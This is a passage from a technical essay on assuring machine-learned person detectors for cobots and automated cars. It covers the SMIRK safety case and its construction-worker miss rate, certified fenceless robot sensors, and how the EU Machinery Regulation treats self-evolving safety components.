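The requirements stage turns that sentence into numerical limits. For example, the detector may miss pedestrians within 50 m in at most 7 percent of images. Borg and colleagues took the required accuracy of 93 percent from an example in the AMLAS guidance and adapted the other limits from earlier research. They then checked in trials that 93 percent worked for SMIRK. None of these limits comes from a calculation of how many pedestrians the car may hit.

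Paterson and colleagues illustrate such a calculation with a car that must stop at stop signs. The engineers first decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver. They divide that by the number of signs in those 1,000 miles to get the acceptable chance of missing one sign. They then use the camera's frame rate and the rule for combining images to work out how often the network must detect the sign. The example ends by requiring detection in 95 percent of images taken within 80 m of the sign, but Paterson and colleagues give no figures for the earlier steps, so the reader can't check how they reached that requirement.

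### Data and learning

Under AMLAS, data should be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. SMIRK's images come from the simulator, which labels every pixel correctly, so they avoid COCO's problem of missing labels. Eight pedestrian figures each cross or walk along the road in 616 combinations of speed, angle and distance, which gives 4,928 scenarios. Another 100 scenarios show spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders crossing the road.

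Completeness is harder to establish. The data must include every type of pedestrian in the operational design domain. The data meet this requirement only because Borg and colleagues took the list of types from the simulator's catalogue, where the only child is a boy and the only road worker is a man. The requirement would have been much harder to meet if the list had been based on the people who walk along Swedish roads.

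They divided the figures among three data sets so that no figure appeared in both training and testing. The network learned from two men and a woman in casual or business clothes. The final verification set contained a businesswoman, the child and the construction worker. This is a stricter test than one on new images of the figures used in training.

For the learning stage, Borg and colleagues trained the network and set its score threshold at 0.448, which kept false detections to one per 1,000 images in the development data. They trained a second network, an autoencoder, to compress and reconstruct pictures of pedestrians. If the reconstruction differs too much from the original, SMIRK treats the object as out of distribution and doesn't brake for it.

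### The construction worker

Engineers from a company that had not developed the network ran the verification tests on 208,884 images. The main results were:

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With out-of-distribution check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
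| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone produced too many false detections, and the check solved that problem. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK met every requirement. However, one requirement is that 99 percent of five-image runs must be acceptable, which allows 1 percent to fail. The test report allows 3 percent, and the result of 2.3 percent passes only under that looser limit.

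The check also raised the number of misses within 50 m from 165 to 2,927. In the results for each figure, the child accounts for 249 of these misses and the businesswoman for at most 87, which leaves at least 2,591 for the construction worker. He appears in about a third of the 92,592 images at this range, so SMIRK missed him in roughly 8 percent of his images, above the 7 percent limit. Without the check, the detector missed him only 54 times across all distances.

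Borg and colleagues don't report this figure. They examined children separately as the most difficult group and found that SMIRK met the limits for them. The autoencoder probably rejected the construction worker because his clothes looked unlike those of the three figures in the training data. AAA, the American motoring organisation, says high-visibility clothing may still be a problem for real braking systems too. In a factory, almost everyone near the robot may be wearing work clothes.

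### Driving the simulated car

In the deployment stage, Borg and colleagues connected the network to the simulated car. They selected 25 scenarios with pedestrians from 2,430 possible combinations, so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 m away, and the car hit them at almost its full speed of 16 m/s. Both collisions still count as passes, because the test requires only that SMIRK start to brake. SMIRK also ignored the shapes in all 13 scenarios without a pedestrian. Repeating the scenarios with slightly different numbers gave the same pass/fail results.

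Four of the 25 scenarios involved the construction worker, and SMIRK braked for him in all eight runs, including the repeats. That is weak evidence against the problem seen in the image tests. If SMIRK had an 8 percent chance of rejecting him in each run, it would still pass all eight about half the time. Once SMIRK rejects an object, it continues to treat it as an anomaly whatever the later images show.

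The rule makes some sense in a car, where the driver can still brake. Nobody is at the wheel of a cobot.

### The same argument for a cobot cell

A cobot team that copied SMIRK would have to reverse two of its design choices. An unfamiliar object would have to stop the arm instead of being ignored, and the team would have to set the score threshold by how many misses it can accept. S2DeMa's designers apparently didn't set their threshold that way either.

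The reasoning from the stop-sign example then turns "the arm does not strike a person" into a requirement for the network. In this illustration, the robot needs PL d, people approach it 20 times an hour, and the camera records 30 images a second.

| Claim | Requirement | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The arm does not strike a person | Below 0.000001 dangerous failures per hour | Limit for PL d |
| The detector uses only its share of this limit | Below 0.0000005 per hour | Decision to keep half for other faults |
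| The detector reports each approaching person in time | At most 1 miss in 40 million approaches | Count of approaches in the cell |
| "In time" means within 0.3 seconds | At least one detection in nine images | Measured stopping time and cell layout |
| The network detects people in single images | At most 14% missed | Assumption that misses are independent |

The last requirement allows twice as many misses as SMIRK's. A team could check it with a few thousand images only by assuming that misses are independent, as the Fraunhofer calculation does, so the team has to test whole approaches instead.

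The team could record people walking up to the arm in the real cell and sort the recordings by condition, such as upright, crouching, carrying a box or wearing a protective suit. The recordings should also include people who are only partly in view. SMIRK's detector missed 16 percent of pedestrians cut off by the edge of the image, and the out-of-distribution check raised this to 22 percent. If the team records 3,000 independent approaches in each condition and the detector misses none, it can say with 95 percent confidence for each condition that the miss rate is below one in 1,000.

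The requirement is 40,000 times stricter. Testing it directly would take 120 million approaches without a miss, or six million hours at 20 approaches an hour. Adding an independent laser scanner with the same miss rate would still leave the combined miss rate 40 times too high.

At this point, someone has to judge whether the network's design, the scanner and the faults already repaired justify believing in a rate that nobody has measured. Someone also has to judge whether the list of conditions is complete, because no number of recorded approaches can show that the team has thought of every way a worker might look. The team can avoid part of this difficulty by changing the claim so that the arm always relies on power and force limiting. The detector's requirement can then be much looser, but the robot loses the extra speed that justified the camera.

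### Complete in form

Critics of safety cases worry that the people who write them want the system to pass. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that without a systematic search for weaknesses, a review can suffer from confirmation bias and become superficial. The two limits for runs of five images may be a mistake, but a team hoping to find a failure would probably have noticed that 2.3 percent is above 1 percent.

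Simulated evidence is another weakness. Apart from moving clouds, almost nothing in SMIRK's scenes varies unless a programmer adds it. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the non-pedestrian examples. The network needed images of cylinders in training before it could tell people from simple shapes, and a real road contains many other objects. *PCICF* (2025) says the data don't represent city crossings well enough because they never show more than one pedestrian, and extends them with groups of up to three on each side. Single-person data would also be inadequate for a cobot cell with two workers. *Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Needs Stronger Assurances Driven by Risks* nevertheless expects most evidence for cobots to come from simulators, because taking measurements around a working robot can be dangerous.

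A safety case can also have every required part and still be weak. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* offers a prototype tool that automatically creates a safety case as engineers work through the stages. The tool can check that a test report exists, but not whether the test was hard enough. SMIRK's argument and its 34 items aren't proof in any ordinary sense that the component has achieved its safety goals, although AI Sweden's *SMIRK and MoreSMIRK datasets* describes them as "proof". Borg and colleagues stress that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

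### Writing down the doubts

One way to answer these criticisms is to include doubts in the argument. Safety engineers call a specific reason to doubt a claim a defeater. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains how to handle defeaters with a method called Assurance 2.0. The team must refute each defeater, change the system to reduce its effect, or openly accept it as a remaining risk. For SMIRK, one defeater would be "the out-of-distribution check rejects people in work clothes". The team couldn't refute it, given the test results, so they would have to retrain the autoencoder, change what happens after a rejection, or state that SMIRK protects construction workers less well than other people.

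*Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a written record for each doubt, or "defeater", with the reason for raising it, the assumptions behind it and its possible effect on the argument. If the team dismisses a doubt, it has to record why, so that a reviewer can check the reasoning. This helps only if the team raises the difficult doubts. *Defeater Cards* also warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters, presumably easy ones that a team lists just to dismiss them.

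Confidence can also be expressed in numbers, for example by comparing how likely a test result would be if the claim were true and if it were false. Suppose the claim is that a detector finds crouching workers. A detector that does might pass a test on standing workers 99 percent of the time, and one that doesn't might pass it 98 percent of the time, so passing is almost no evidence for the claim. If the figures for a test on crouching workers were 99 and 10 percent, passing would be about ten times as likely if the claim were true. But someone has to estimate these percentages, and *Defeater Cards* cautions that people can manipulate confidence figures to create an illusion of rigour. Assurance 2.0 leaves the threshold for sufficient confidence to the people who know the system and its risks.

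Paterson and colleagues have also updated AMLAS itself. Their deployment stage requires engineers to record their assumptions about the final hardware and software, and to repeat tests if these change. A cobot team would need this if it trained a network on a large computer, then compressed it to run on a small one beside the robot. Monitoring continues after installation and can reopen the original hazard analysis, as happened with a tool that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to systems that learn by trial and error. The Lloyd's Register Foundation describes AMLAS as one of three parts of a broader safety argument that also covers ethics and the system as a whole. The central difficulty for a cobot remains, and Paterson and colleagues still list how to choose precise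 safety metrics and justify data requirements as open questions.

Independent review is probably the best protection against a team's optimism, but the reviewers have to be independent enough. Reviewers from the organisations that built SMIRK formally inspected its requirements and its data specification. A separate company ran the verification tests, but it belonged to the same project. Readers can calculate the construction worker's miss rate with a few subtractions from the published tables, which is a good reason to publish safety cases in full. Borg and colleagues found that companies were very reluctant to do so under their own names because they feared liability.

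## Robots certified to work without fences, and what the certificates cover

The person detectors described so far are research systems without safety certificates. By late 2026, however, factories could buy robots and sensors certified to protect people without a fence. A certificate applies to a named product and a stated function, so its relevance to learned vision depends on what physically detects the person and whether the certified function includes a trained network.

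| System | What detects the person | What the certificate or rating covers | Trained network in the certified part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonair ADAR One, a sensor | Echoes of ultrasound | The sensor, to PL d | None described |
| Mantis MR-1, a robot arm | Range sensors of an unstated type | The arm's safety functions, to PL d | Unclear |
| Sensory Robotics SR-1, an add-on for existing robots | Reflected light | The system, under UL 1740 | Unclear |
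| Algorized and KUKA demonstration | Radar and a learned classifier | The radar sensor, to SIL 2 | No, only the sensor has a rating |
| NVIDIA Halos for Robotics, a computing platform | Sensors and software that the customer adds | Parts of the platform | No, the customer supplies the detector |

SIL, or safety integrity level, is the grading scale of IEC 61508. For a function in frequent use, SIL 2 sets the same limits on dangerous failures per hour as PL d.

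### An ultrasonic sensor and its test cylinders

Sonair, a Norwegian company, has published the certificate and manual for its sensor. According to the *ADAR One user manual*, the sensor emits pulses of ultrasound and picks up the echoes with an array of receivers. It calculates distance from the time an echo takes to return, about 12 milliseconds for an object 2 m away, and direction from small differences in arrival time between the receivers. The sensor converts the echoes into points in space and switches off its safety output if it finds an intrusion into a protective zone drawn by an engineer. It does not recognise people, so a trolley in the zone also switches off the output.

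exida's *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026) gives the sensor a PFHD of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, within the range for PL d. This figure comes from the failure rates of the parts. Together they fail dangerously 2,951 times per billion hours, and the self-tests catch 2,801 of those failures. The other 150 per billion hours are the PFHD. It doesn't include cases in which a working sensor fails to detect someone because their clothes absorb sound. Sonair warns that fur and faux fur can have this effect, and tells designers to run their own tests if people might wear them.

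A separate set of tests covers what the sensor can detect. A cylinder 70 mm across, wrapped in two layers of corduroy, represents a leg, and the sensor has to detect it at up to 2.5 m over most of its field of view. A 155 mm cylinder represents a torso, which the sensor has to detect at up to 3 m. Both sizes are meant to represent people older than 14.

An ultrasonic sensor can therefore have systematic failures too, and would probably miss the same fur coat repeatedly. But engineers know from acoustics which surfaces and shapes return a weak echo, so a few test cylinders can represent many people. No such test object exists for a CNN. Its response to a corduroy cylinder would reveal nothing about how it handles a crouching worker.

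Sonair had to adapt the tests because IEC 61496, the standard for protective sensors, defines detection in optical terms. Sonair's chief executive, Knut Sandven, explains in *Sonair ADAR One 3D ultrasonic sensor is now safety-certified* (Wessling, 2026) that the company restated the tests for sound using IEC 62998, a newer standard that isn't tied to one technology. The documents for the assessors ran to thousands of pages. The makers of a learned detector could try the same route, but they would first have to find a measurable property that determines whether the network detects a person.

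A buyer still has to check that the cell fits the certified conditions. Sonair lists a demand rate of four requests to stop per hour. The illustrative cell in the safety case had 20 approaches an hour, so its designer would have to check whether the certified figures still applied. To reduce false alarms, the sensor can also wait until several pulses in a row detect an object before it stops the robot. Each extra pulse takes 56 to 77 milliseconds, during which a person walks another 9 to 12 cm. The two outer warning zones have no performance level, so a robot that slows down in response to them still needs the inner zone for protection.

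### Certified systems with less public detail

The SR-1 measures distance with light instead of sound. Vision Systems Design's *Sensory Robotics Launches UL-Certified 3D Virtual Robot Safety System* (2026) describes time-of-flight sensors that monitor the space around an existing robot. The robot runs at full speed when the space is clear, slows as a person approaches, and stops if "someone or something" gets too close. Such a system does not need to recognise people, because it can stop for any reflection inside a zone. But Robotics & Automation News (2026) mentions a smart control system that "understands its surroundings", which could mean a trained network or a program that compares distances.

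The SR-1 is certified under UL 1740, an American standard for robots, according to Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Sensory Robotics Launches UL-Certified 3D Virtual Robot Safety System*. University of Cincinnati's *Fences down, human-robot collaboration up for Sensory Robotics* (2026) reports that the system's certifications cover, among other things, whether it fails safely. This matters when a sensor breaks or a signal is lost, but a network that overlooks a person hasn't broken down, so its self-tests would find nothing wrong.

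FreeMove, an older time-of-flight system from Veo Robotics, shows more clearly how a manufacturer can reach PL d with light. Each sensor had two imagers, so the system could check every pixel against a second measurement, and a safety processor compared the results of two computer boards. FreeMove had a certificate for PL d, Category 3. This duplication works because both imagers measure the same physical distance, so a disagreement indicates a fault. Comparing two copies of a CNN would not reveal a missed worker, because both copies would make the same error.

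FreeMove also casts doubt on the headline of New Equipment Digest's *Sonair's ADAR One Becomes First 3D Sensor Certified for Human-Robot Safety*, as does a camera that SICK, a German sensor maker, launched in 2023. *SICK launches ‘first’ 3D ToF camera with PL c* (Allinson, 2023) reports a lower performance level for the camera, but it was already a safety-rated 3D sensor. Sonair's narrower claim to have the first ultrasonic sensor that meets these standards is more plausible.

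The Mantis MR-1 is the most ambitious of the certified products. In February, Mantis Robotics (2026) announced that SGS Fimko, a Finnish certifier, had certified the arm to ISO 10218-1 and ISO 13849-1, with all 47 safety functions at PL d. The arm can carry 5 kg, reach 900 mm and move at up to 10 m/s. It adjusts its speed using "range-based object detection", which could mean sensing by sound, radar or light.

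*Robot System* (2023), a patent application that Patsnap lists under Mantis's name, describes proximity sensors on the robot's moving parts. A safety module monitors the robot's speed and its distance from objects, and changes the robot's safety status when something comes closer than a set threshold. Such a module needs no trained network. The finished product may differ from the application, though, and Mantis also credits "Physical AI" for the robot's abilities. *Fenceless MR-1 Robot Sets New Benchmark for Human-Robot Safety* (Leonida, 2026) attributes the robot's three-dimensional awareness to AI. Neither account makes clear whether that AI is part of the functions SGS Fimko certified or only helps the arm plan its movements.

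Speed makes the sensors' range and response time especially important. At 10 m/s, the arm would travel a metre during a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, more than its own reach. It therefore has to slow down well before a person is within reach, but Mantis's announcement doesn't give the distance at which the sensors detect someone. The Robot Report's *Mantis Robotics launches dual-arm, fenceless robot* (2026) repeats the company's description of its safety platform as a reflex system that needs no external sensors, and doesn't give a range either.

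Mantis calls the arm "safe-out-of-the-box", but a certificate to ISO 10218-1 covers only the arm, and somebody still has to assess each installation.

### Learned detectors on certified hardware

Algorized, which develops people-sensing software, openly bases its system on a trained model. At a trade show in January 2026, Algorized and the robot maker KUKA demonstrated an arm that uses radar to tell whether something nearby is a human, a robot or an "asset" (Algorized, 2026). The company says this applies the safety logic where it matters and keeps the rest of the cell productive.

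Radar could detect a person who is standing still, which the motion detector at Fraunhofer can't do. Algorized claims that its radar sensor picks up the person's breathing and heartbeat. This is physically plausible because the sensor works at around 60 GHz, where the wavelength is 5 mm. If a chest moves by 1 mm, the path to the chest and back changes by 2 mm, or two fifths of a wavelength, which is a large shift in the returning wave. But the announcement gives no miss rate, and its claim of "zero latency" can't be literally true of any sensor.

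The SIL 2 rating covers the Texas Instruments radar sensor but not Algorized's model. Texas Instruments has tested this type of sensor against a standard for protective radar that requires the sensor to detect a target within a set zone. Deciding whether the target is a person or a trolley is a further step.

NVIDIA offers a platform on which other companies can build a detector. It says its industrial computer has a separate safety processor that is "SIL 3 capable", meaning that a customer could use the processor in a SIL 3 function if the rest of the design also qualified. The operating system is certified to automotive safety standards. In one configuration, AI programs and safety-critical functions run in separate partitions, so that a crash in the AI programs doesn't disturb the safety-critical functions.

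Agility, which makes the humanoid robot Digit, is building this platform into its own human-detection system. The platform can help show that the computer ran the network correctly and on time, but not that the network's answer was right. NVIDIA also publishes a reference design in which external cameras and AI control a robot's behaviour. Any customer who relies on that design to protect people would have to measure how often it fails to detect someone.

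### A certified stop underneath a learned camera

Robots that combine a safety sensor with a neural network usually use them for different tasks. New Equipment Digest describes Sonair's sensor as an independent layer beneath a robot's cameras and AI, not a replacement for them. The network finds parts, plans movements and may signal the robot to slow down. The sensor can stop the robot regardless of the network's output, and the network can't cancel that stop.

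A network can save time even without that power. Suppose a protective stop and restart take ten seconds. A camera detects a worker 3 m away, and the control program sends the arm to a job on the far side of the bench. The worker collects a finished part while the scanner's protective field stays clear, so the robot doesn't have to stop. If the network misses the worker, the robot continues its original job, the scanner stops it as usual, and ten seconds are lost.

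The certified channel has to limit the robot's speed as well as detect people. In the worked example, an arm moving at 1.0 m/s needed a separation distance of 1.08 m. If the network classified the cell as empty and raised the speed to 2.0 m/s, the same brakes would take 0.6 seconds to stop the arm, and the required distance would grow to 2.11 m. A scanner with a 1.08 m field would then detect a worker too late. The design works only if a safety-rated monitor keeps the arm from exceeding the speed the engineer used to size the field.

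### "That is only a trolley"

Suppose a worker pushes a loaded trolley towards the arm, bent so low behind it that the camera captures only a cap and part of one shoulder. The scanner detects something in its field and sends a stop request. The network draws a box around the trolley, gives that detection a score of 0.94, and detects no person.

If the network cannot override the scanner, the arm stops when the scanner detects a worker, and the factory loses a few seconds. If the network can cancel the stop, it may misclassify the worker as a trolley and let the arm continue towards them. The scanner would have worked correctly and its certificate would still be valid, but the scanner would no longer protect the worker.

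Suppose the scanner misses one approach in 100 million and the network misclassifies one approaching person in 1,000 as an object. If either device can stop the robot, the combined miss rate is no higher than the scanner's. But if the network can cancel the scanner's stop, the system fails whenever either device is wrong, so its miss rate is about one in 1,000, and a better scanner would barely lower it. With 20 approaches an hour, that is one dangerous failure every 50 hours, a rate 20,000 times the limit for PL d.

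Sandven told Wessling that a humanoid robot has to tell a person from an object and treat them differently, and that a certified sensor is an obvious part of doing so. The sensor can help, but Algorized's classifier makes that distinction, which isn't included in the function that exida certified. If the label "asset" allows the robot to keep moving when it would otherwise stop, the classifier is part of the safety function and needs its own evidence.

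Factories already cancel some stops safely. When a pallet approaches a light curtain, extra sensors detect it and briefly suspend the curtain so the pallet can pass, a practice called muting. Engineers arrange these sensors so that a walking person is unlikely to trigger them in the same sequence, and they assess the arrangement as a safety function. Sonair's device ignores objects inside exclusion zones, which an engineer draws in advance, and an assessor can check whether anyone could stand in one. If a network instead learns to ignore trolleys, the ignored area moves with anything it identifies as a trolley, correctly or not.

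In cells with power and force limiting, a useful compromise could be to let the network replace a full stop with movement at 50 mm/s, the speed that Bricher and Müller calculated for the most sensitive parts of the body in their cell. A certified speed monitor would enforce that speed, so if a mistake by the network led to contact, it would stay within the limits for pain and injury. The trolley would still slow production, but less than before.

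### A learned monitor on a production line

In 2026, the South Korean robot maker Neuromeka ran a two-armed cobot on a live production line at its Pohang factory, with a neural network as the proximity monitor. The robot inserted cables into electric motors and soldered them (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, 2026). It worked without a fence for 5 hours and 10 minutes and produced 108 motors. Workers came to the cell every 12 to 15 minutes to load parts and remove finished motors.

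A laser sensor at the corner of the workstation measures the surroundings in three dimensions. A program divides the space into cubes 5 cm wide and marks which of them contain the robot, its tool or something else. A convolutional network then estimates, ten times a second, which cubes contain an obstacle, including some the laser can't detect. The robot stops if the network marks more than 0.1 percent of the stop zone, which covers the active workspace, as occupied. If only the slow-down zone, which extends 0.3 to 0.6 m beyond the table, exceeds that threshold, the robot runs at 70 percent of normal speed.

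Kim and colleagues trained this network in simulation on boxes of random size and movement, which stood for workers and other obstacles. It therefore doesn't need a definition of a person, which makes it more like a scanner than like the detectors in S2DeMa or the Fraunhofer laboratory. However, the simulated training made it report obstacles where there were none, so they added less than eight minutes of real recordings with no people present and labelled all the space in them as free. These recordings taught the network to ignore cables and tubing, but they included no examples of a real hand beside a cable, where the network should still detect the hand.

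The 0.1 percent rule also makes the smallest detectable object depend on the size of the zone. For example, a stop zone of 2 cubic metres contains 16,000 cubes, so the network has to mark more than 16 of them before the robot stops. A flat hand might touch about 8 to 30 cubes, depending on how it lies across the grid. In a zone twice as large, the threshold would be 32 cubes, and a hand alone probably wouldn't reach it.

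Someone walking at 1.6 m/s crosses the 0.3 m slow-down zone in 0.19 seconds, so the network may process only one or two scans before the person reaches the stop zone.

Kim and colleagues also checked what would happen if the robot hit someone at the reduced speed. The arm's maximum kinetic energy was 0.295 joules, which is below the limits they used for hands, arms and chest but 2.7 times the limit for the face. They consider contact with the face unlikely because the tool stays between 0.9 and 1.2 m above the floor, but a worker bending over the table could have their face at that height. Reducing the speed to 43 percent would meet the limit for the face, but only for blunt contact in which the head is free to move away. That may not cover contact with the soldering iron that one of the arms holds.

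The monitor's productivity figures come from replaying recordings of ten motors being produced. Production took 9 percent longer with the learned monitor than with no safety interventions, and 23 percent longer with a simple rule that stopped the robot whenever anything came within 0.2 m of the table. The simple rule had no slow-down mode, so some of the network's advantage may come from slowing the robot instead of stopping it, which a conventional scanner can also trigger.

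Kim and colleagues call the monitor a "research prototype rather than a certified industrial safety system" and say that certification would need much more rigorous validation. The length of the run supports their caution, since workers would have made only roughly 25 visits in that time. Even if the network detected every visit, this would show with 95 percent confidence only that it misses fewer than about one in nine. The robot also has a conventional function that stops it in a collision, so the network wasn't the only protection.

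### What accident records can reveal

In November 2023, a robot at a vegetable-packing plant in Goseong, South Korea, pressed a robot company employee against a conveyor belt and killed him when he came to check the machine. The robot probably didn't fail to recognise a person, although this is the accident most often cited as an example of that failure. News outlets around the world had reported that the robot mistook the man for a box of peppers, but local police soon told the Associated Press that it was a simple machine without AI that picked up boxes and put them on pallets. Its sensors detected boxes, and security footage suggested that the man was carrying one when he came near, which may have triggered the arm. One police official explicitly rejected the idea that the robot had confused a human with a box.

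On that account, the robot wasn't trying to recognise people, so better recognition wouldn't have corrected an error in its vision. The more relevant failure is that a man could stand within reach of a powered robot without any safety function stopping it. A locked gate or an ordinary scanner might have prevented his death.

Larger collections of accidents also mostly concern conventional robots. Larry Layne of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health identified 41 robot-related deaths in the United States between 1992 and 2017. In 78 percent of them, a robot moving under its own power struck the victim, often during maintenance. Sanders, Şener and Chen later found 77 robot accidents in the severe-injury reports that American employers filed between 2015 and 2022. These records help identify dangerous tasks and support protecting workers during maintenance, when they may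 have bypassed the normal safeguards. A camera that guards only normal production wouldn't help then.

Injury reports are of limited use for judging learned vision. A report may record a crushed finger and the task the worker was doing, but it seldom includes the detector's output in the second before contact. It also omits near misses and the number of hours that similar robots ran without an accident.

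Even a very poor detector might not stand out in such data. Suppose 1,000 robots with learned person detection each run for 4,000 hours a year, and their detectors fail dangerously at 100 times the PL d limit. There would be 400 dangerous failures a year. If one in 200 caused a reportable injury, because the person was usually out of the arm's path or stepped back in time, there would be two more cases a year in the national records.

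Investigators could learn more from a single accident if the cell had stored its camera images and the exact version of the network. They could run the same images through the same weights to see whether the network missed the worker again. They could then make new recordings with different clothing or poses to look for the cause.

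## What law and standards require of learned safety functions

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive. From 20 January 2027, it will require machines sold in the European Union to log each new version of their safety software and keep the entry for five years. Machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" will also have to record how that software reaches its decisions and keep the data for one year. National authorities can request these records to check that a machine complies with the law. Experts disagree about whether the second requirement applies to a cobot with an ordinary trained CNN.

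### Who assesses the machine

Most manufacturers assess their own machines, declare that they comply, and attach the CE mark. Part A of the Regulation's Annex I lists six kinds of product for which an independent organisation, called a notified body, must take part in the assessment. Two of the six involve machine learning. Point 5 covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Point 6 covers machines with a built-in system of this kind that has not been sold separately, and the notified body has to assess only that system.

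The manufacturer can choose one of three procedures. In the first, the notified body examines the design and the manufacturer ensures that every unit matches it. In the second, the notified body assesses and monitors the manufacturer's whole quality system. In the third, the notified body examines each unit, which could suit a cobot cell built for one production line. A factory that builds a cell for its own use counts as a manufacturer and has the same duties. Machines built specially for research and used temporarily in laboratories are exempt, which probably covers prototypes like S2DeMa.

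Light curtains and laser scanners are in Part B of the same annex, under "protective devices designed to detect the presence of persons". Their manufacturers need a notified body unless they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Harmonised standards are European standards that the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal. A product that follows one is presumed to meet the legal requirements which that standard covers.

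### What the control system has to do

Annex III contains the safety requirements, including that errors in the logic of a control system must not lead to hazardous situations. Taken literally, this would rule out any detector that ever misses a person. But where the state of the art does not allow a machine to meet every objective, the annex requires the design to come as close as possible. The Regulation does not specify an acceptable miss rate or a performance level.

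Several other requirements would affect a cobot with a learned detector:

- Users must be able to test the safety functions where applicable, and the manufacturer must supply any special equipment they need. A CNN has no equivalent of a light curtain's test rod.
- Nothing may prevent the machine from stopping once it has received a stop command. A network that cancelled a scanner's stop because it had identified a trolley would appear to break this rule. A designer might suspend the scanner before it sends the command, as in muting, but would then have to justify that function.
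- The machine must not change its own settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while it is learning.
- Where people and machines share a space, the design must address the risk of contact and the psychological stress of working beside the machine.

Self-evolving control systems must also keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, record their safety decisions, and allow people to correct the machine at all times. Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must respond appropriately to people's words and gestures and communicate its planned actions to operators.

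### Is a frozen network self-evolving?

If a company freezes a person detector's weights after training and testing, the detector it sells no longer learns. The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether points 5 and 6 cover such a detector.

Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that a network with frozen weights still counts as self-evolving. It treats training as a form of evolution, because the network's behaviour emerges from data instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. For Intertek, the system's ability to respond to patterns it has never encountered matters most, and freezing the weights doesn't remove that ability. Intertek sells AI assessments, so it would benefit if this reading prevailed. But the argument addresses the right problem, since a CNN's missed detections come from its training and remain after someone freezes it.

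Zoder (2026) takes the opposite view, that fully trained AI falls outside points 5 and 6, in *Die neue Maschinen-Verordnung EU 2023/1230*, a presentation for Austria's metal technology industry. He cites recital 55, part of the preamble that explains the Regulation's aims. Johann Zoder represented Austria when the 2006 directive was drawn up and is now a consultant to the industry association.

That recital does not clearly settle the question. It excludes software that can neither learn nor evolve and that is programmed only to carry out particular automated functions (quoted in full in Gorenflos López, 2025, *Regulierte Intelligenz*, a talk for the German engineering association VDMA). A frozen CNN fits the first condition because it can no longer learn. It fits the second less well, because a training program set its weights and nobody can list everything it will treat as a person. Gorenflos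 López notes that many systems lie between the two extremes, and suggests that official guidance may eventually clarify which ones count.

The rest of the Regulation supports both readings. If every trained network were self-evolving, the phrase "machine learning approaches" would have been enough on its own. The law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) also lists self-evolving behaviour and machine learning as separate elements of what the Regulation means by AI. The rules on risk assessment refer to hazards from a machine's "intended evolution" during its life, which suggests changes after sale.

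On the other hand, a safety detector that kept adjusting its weights in a factory would be hard to reconcile with the ban on hazardous changes to its own rules. If points 5 and 6 covered only such detectors, they would apply to almost no products. The Regulation's criteria for adding products to Part A include a lack of harmonised standards and uncertainty about how to assess the risk, and both apply to a person detector with frozen weights.

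The wording seems to favour Zoder slightly, while the purpose of the rule favours Intertek. There is still no official answer. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Commission's expert group approved the first four chapters of its official guide, on cybersecurity, seat restraints, vibration and overhead power lines, on 5 November 2026, but the group writing the guide had not yet agreed on its draft about AI-powered safety functions. Even the finished guide won't be binding. According to the minutes of the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025), the Commission told the expert group that only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

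### What the two readings mean for a manufacturer

The consequences depend on how the frozen detector reaches the market:

| Product | If training makes a network self-evolving | If only learning after sale does |
|---|---|---|
| Person detector sold separately | Notified body required | Notified body required unless harmonised standards cover all relevant requirements |
| Person detector built into a cobot by its manufacturer | Notified body required for the detector | Manufacturer may assess it alone |

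The dispute matters much more for a company that builds the network into its own cobot than for one that sells the detector separately. Even on Zoder's reading, a separately sold detector is a protective device that detects people, so it belongs in Part B. Its manufacturer could avoid a notified body only with a harmonised standard that fully covers learned detection, and none exists yet. Ordinary cobots are not in either part of the list, so on the narrow reading the cobot manufacturer could sign the declaration without any outside assessment.

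A cautious manufacturer would plan for a notified body in both cases, but might have trouble finding one. Zoder reports that a shortage of guidance and test organisations led to efforts to postpone the assessment procedures for points 5 and 6 by at least 24 months. The EU's July 2026 amendment to the Regulation did not include such a delay. Notified bodies have set up a working group on AI-powered safety features. In April 2025, Ireland's representative asked whether machinery and AI would need two different notified bodies, and the Commission had no definite answer.

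Certificates issued under the old directive remain valid until they expire. But according to the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), a product with one must still meet any new AI requirements that apply to it. A notified body can issue a supplementary certificate for those requirements alone, so the manufacturer doesn't have to repeat the whole examination.

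Retraining can also shift responsibility. Suppose a factory retrains a purchased detector on its own video, which the manufacturer had not planned for, and the new version misses more people. If the factory then needs another protective device that requires changes to the safety control system, it has made a substantial modification under the Regulation. It takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected machinery, including the assessment. A manufacturer that expects customers to retrain its detector would therefore do well to specify in advance what they may change and how they must test the result.

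### The AI Act after the 2026 omnibus

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, also applies to machines. Its definition of AI includes systems that do not adapt after deployment, so frozen networks do not raise the same problem under this law. Mücke and Hubert (2025), in a legal talk on object recognition, count the bounding boxes from a YOLO detector as the kind of output the definition requires.

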